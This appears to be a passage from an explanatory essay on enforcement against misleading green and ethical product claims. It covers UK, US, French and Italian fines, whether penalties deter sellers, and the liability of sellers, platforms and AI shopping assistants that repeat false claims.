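The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Until April 2025, it had to go to court to stop a misleading claim. In 2024, the fashion sellers ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda promised the CMA they would make their green claims clearer, and they paid no fine. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has let the CMA decide for itself whether a company broke the law and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first cases the CMA opened under these powers, in November 2025, concerned pricing and sales tactics.

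The US Green Guides explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deceptive advertising to environmental claims. The FTC revised them in 2012 and in December 2022 asked for comments on a further revision. The 2012 edition advises companies not to use unqualified terms such as "eco-friendly", because consumers may read many benefits into them. It gives no specific guidance on "sustainable" or "organic" and does not cover wages.

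The Guides are not law, though some states, including California, have written parts of them into statute. The FTC has to prove that a claim was deceptive. It usually can't fine a company for a first offense unless the company broke a specific rule or had received formal notice that the practice was illegal. Competitors can also sue over false advertising under federal law, which helps when they can test the product.

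### What recent fines cost

In 2022 the FTC announced penalties of $3 million for Walmart and $2.5 million for Kohl's. Both had sold rayon textiles as bamboo and advertised them as environmentally friendly. The FTC could seek penalties because it had warned both companies about such claims years earlier. At a profit of $4 an item, Walmart would recover its penalty after 750,000 extra sales. That many is plausible for a chain of its size but not for a small trader.

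France fined the fashion seller Shein €40 million in July 2025 for both misleading discounts and environmental claims it couldn't substantiate, so the total doesn't show how much the environmental claims alone cost. A month later, Italy's competition authority fined the company behind Shein's websites €1 million for environmental claims only.

The Italian authority also fined two Armani companies €3.5 million in August 2025 for misleading statements about ethics and social responsibility. This case is closer to the "ethically made" shirt. Armani had presented itself as attentive to workers' safety, but some of its bags came from subcontractors that employed people off the books. Shoppers had no way of noticing this, and the evidence came from police inspections of workshops and a court case in Milan. Armani rejected the findings and said it would appeal.

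The Armani group's revenue was about €2.3 billion in 2024, so the fine equaled about 0.15% of a year's sales. Nobody has published how much the ethical statements increased sales. If they added 1%, or €23 million, and a fifth of that was profit, Armani would have gained €4.6 million in one year, more than the fine. It may have lost more from damage to its reputation than from the fine.

Maximum fines can also be too low. For violations that several EU countries pursue together, national law must allow fines of at least 4% of a company's turnover in those countries. The earlier shirt seller had sales of 1,800 × $40 = $72,000, so a 4% fine would be $2,880. That is less than the $3,200 the false claim earned, so it would not deter the seller even if detection were certain. If the shirt made up only a tenth of the seller's sales, the fine would be $28,800, and lying would be profitable only if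 the chance of detection was below about 11%. Fines based on turnover deter sellers with many products more than those with a single one. Britain's cap is at least £300,000, far more than this seller earned from the claim, but the CMA has limited staff and is unlikely to pursue one small shirt seller.

### Who is liable when an agent repeats a false claim?

A seller who makes a false claim remains liable for it, whether or not an AI repeats it. EU law doesn't require intent. In a 2013 case, a travel agency had advertised hotels as exclusive to it because the hotels had promised this by contract. The hotels broke their promise, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the advertisement could be misleading even though the agency had been careful. So a shop that repeats a brand's false wage claim can't defend itself just by showing that it trusted the brand.

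The same reasoning probably applies to a shop's own AI assistant. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the chatbot had misstated Air Canada's own policy, so the case doesn't settle what happens when an assistant passes on another company's lie.

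Marketplaces and independent AI services have stronger defenses. The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects a platform from liability for illegal content its users post, as long as the platform doesn't know about it and acts quickly once it does. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. A seller's listing fits both descriptions, but a sentence the agent writes itself, such as "This shirt was ethically made", fits less well, especially if the listing said only that suppliers sign a code of conduct. Courts have not settled how far either law covers text a language model writes.

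Who pays the agent may matter as well, because EU consumer law applies to businesses that promote or sell products and to anyone acting on their behalf. A service that earns a commission on the shirt is more likely to be covered than an agent that only the user pays. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software placed on the market from December 9, 2026, provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for overpaying for a shirt.

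Making AI services liable for repeating false claims would give them a reason to check those claims. Suppose a service that repeated a false wage claim would owe 1,800 buyers $5 each, or $9,000 in total. A reliable check that costs $300 would then be worthwhile if the claim had more than a 3.3% chance of being false. But the service could also avoid the risk by never mentioning wages, which would hurt honest factories. A narrower rule would make it liable for presenting a claim as established fact without evidence. It would not be liable if it accurately attributed the claim to the seller and said it had found no confirmation.

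An AI service can also make lying more expensive by keeping a dated copy of each claim and a record of who bought because of it. If a court later finds that the factory underpaid its workers, the service can tell all 1,800 buyers, who would otherwise not have known to complain. Full refunds would cost the seller $72,000. If the $50,000 loss in the original example included no refunds, the total would rise to $122,000. Lying would then be profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 2.6%, down from 6.4%.
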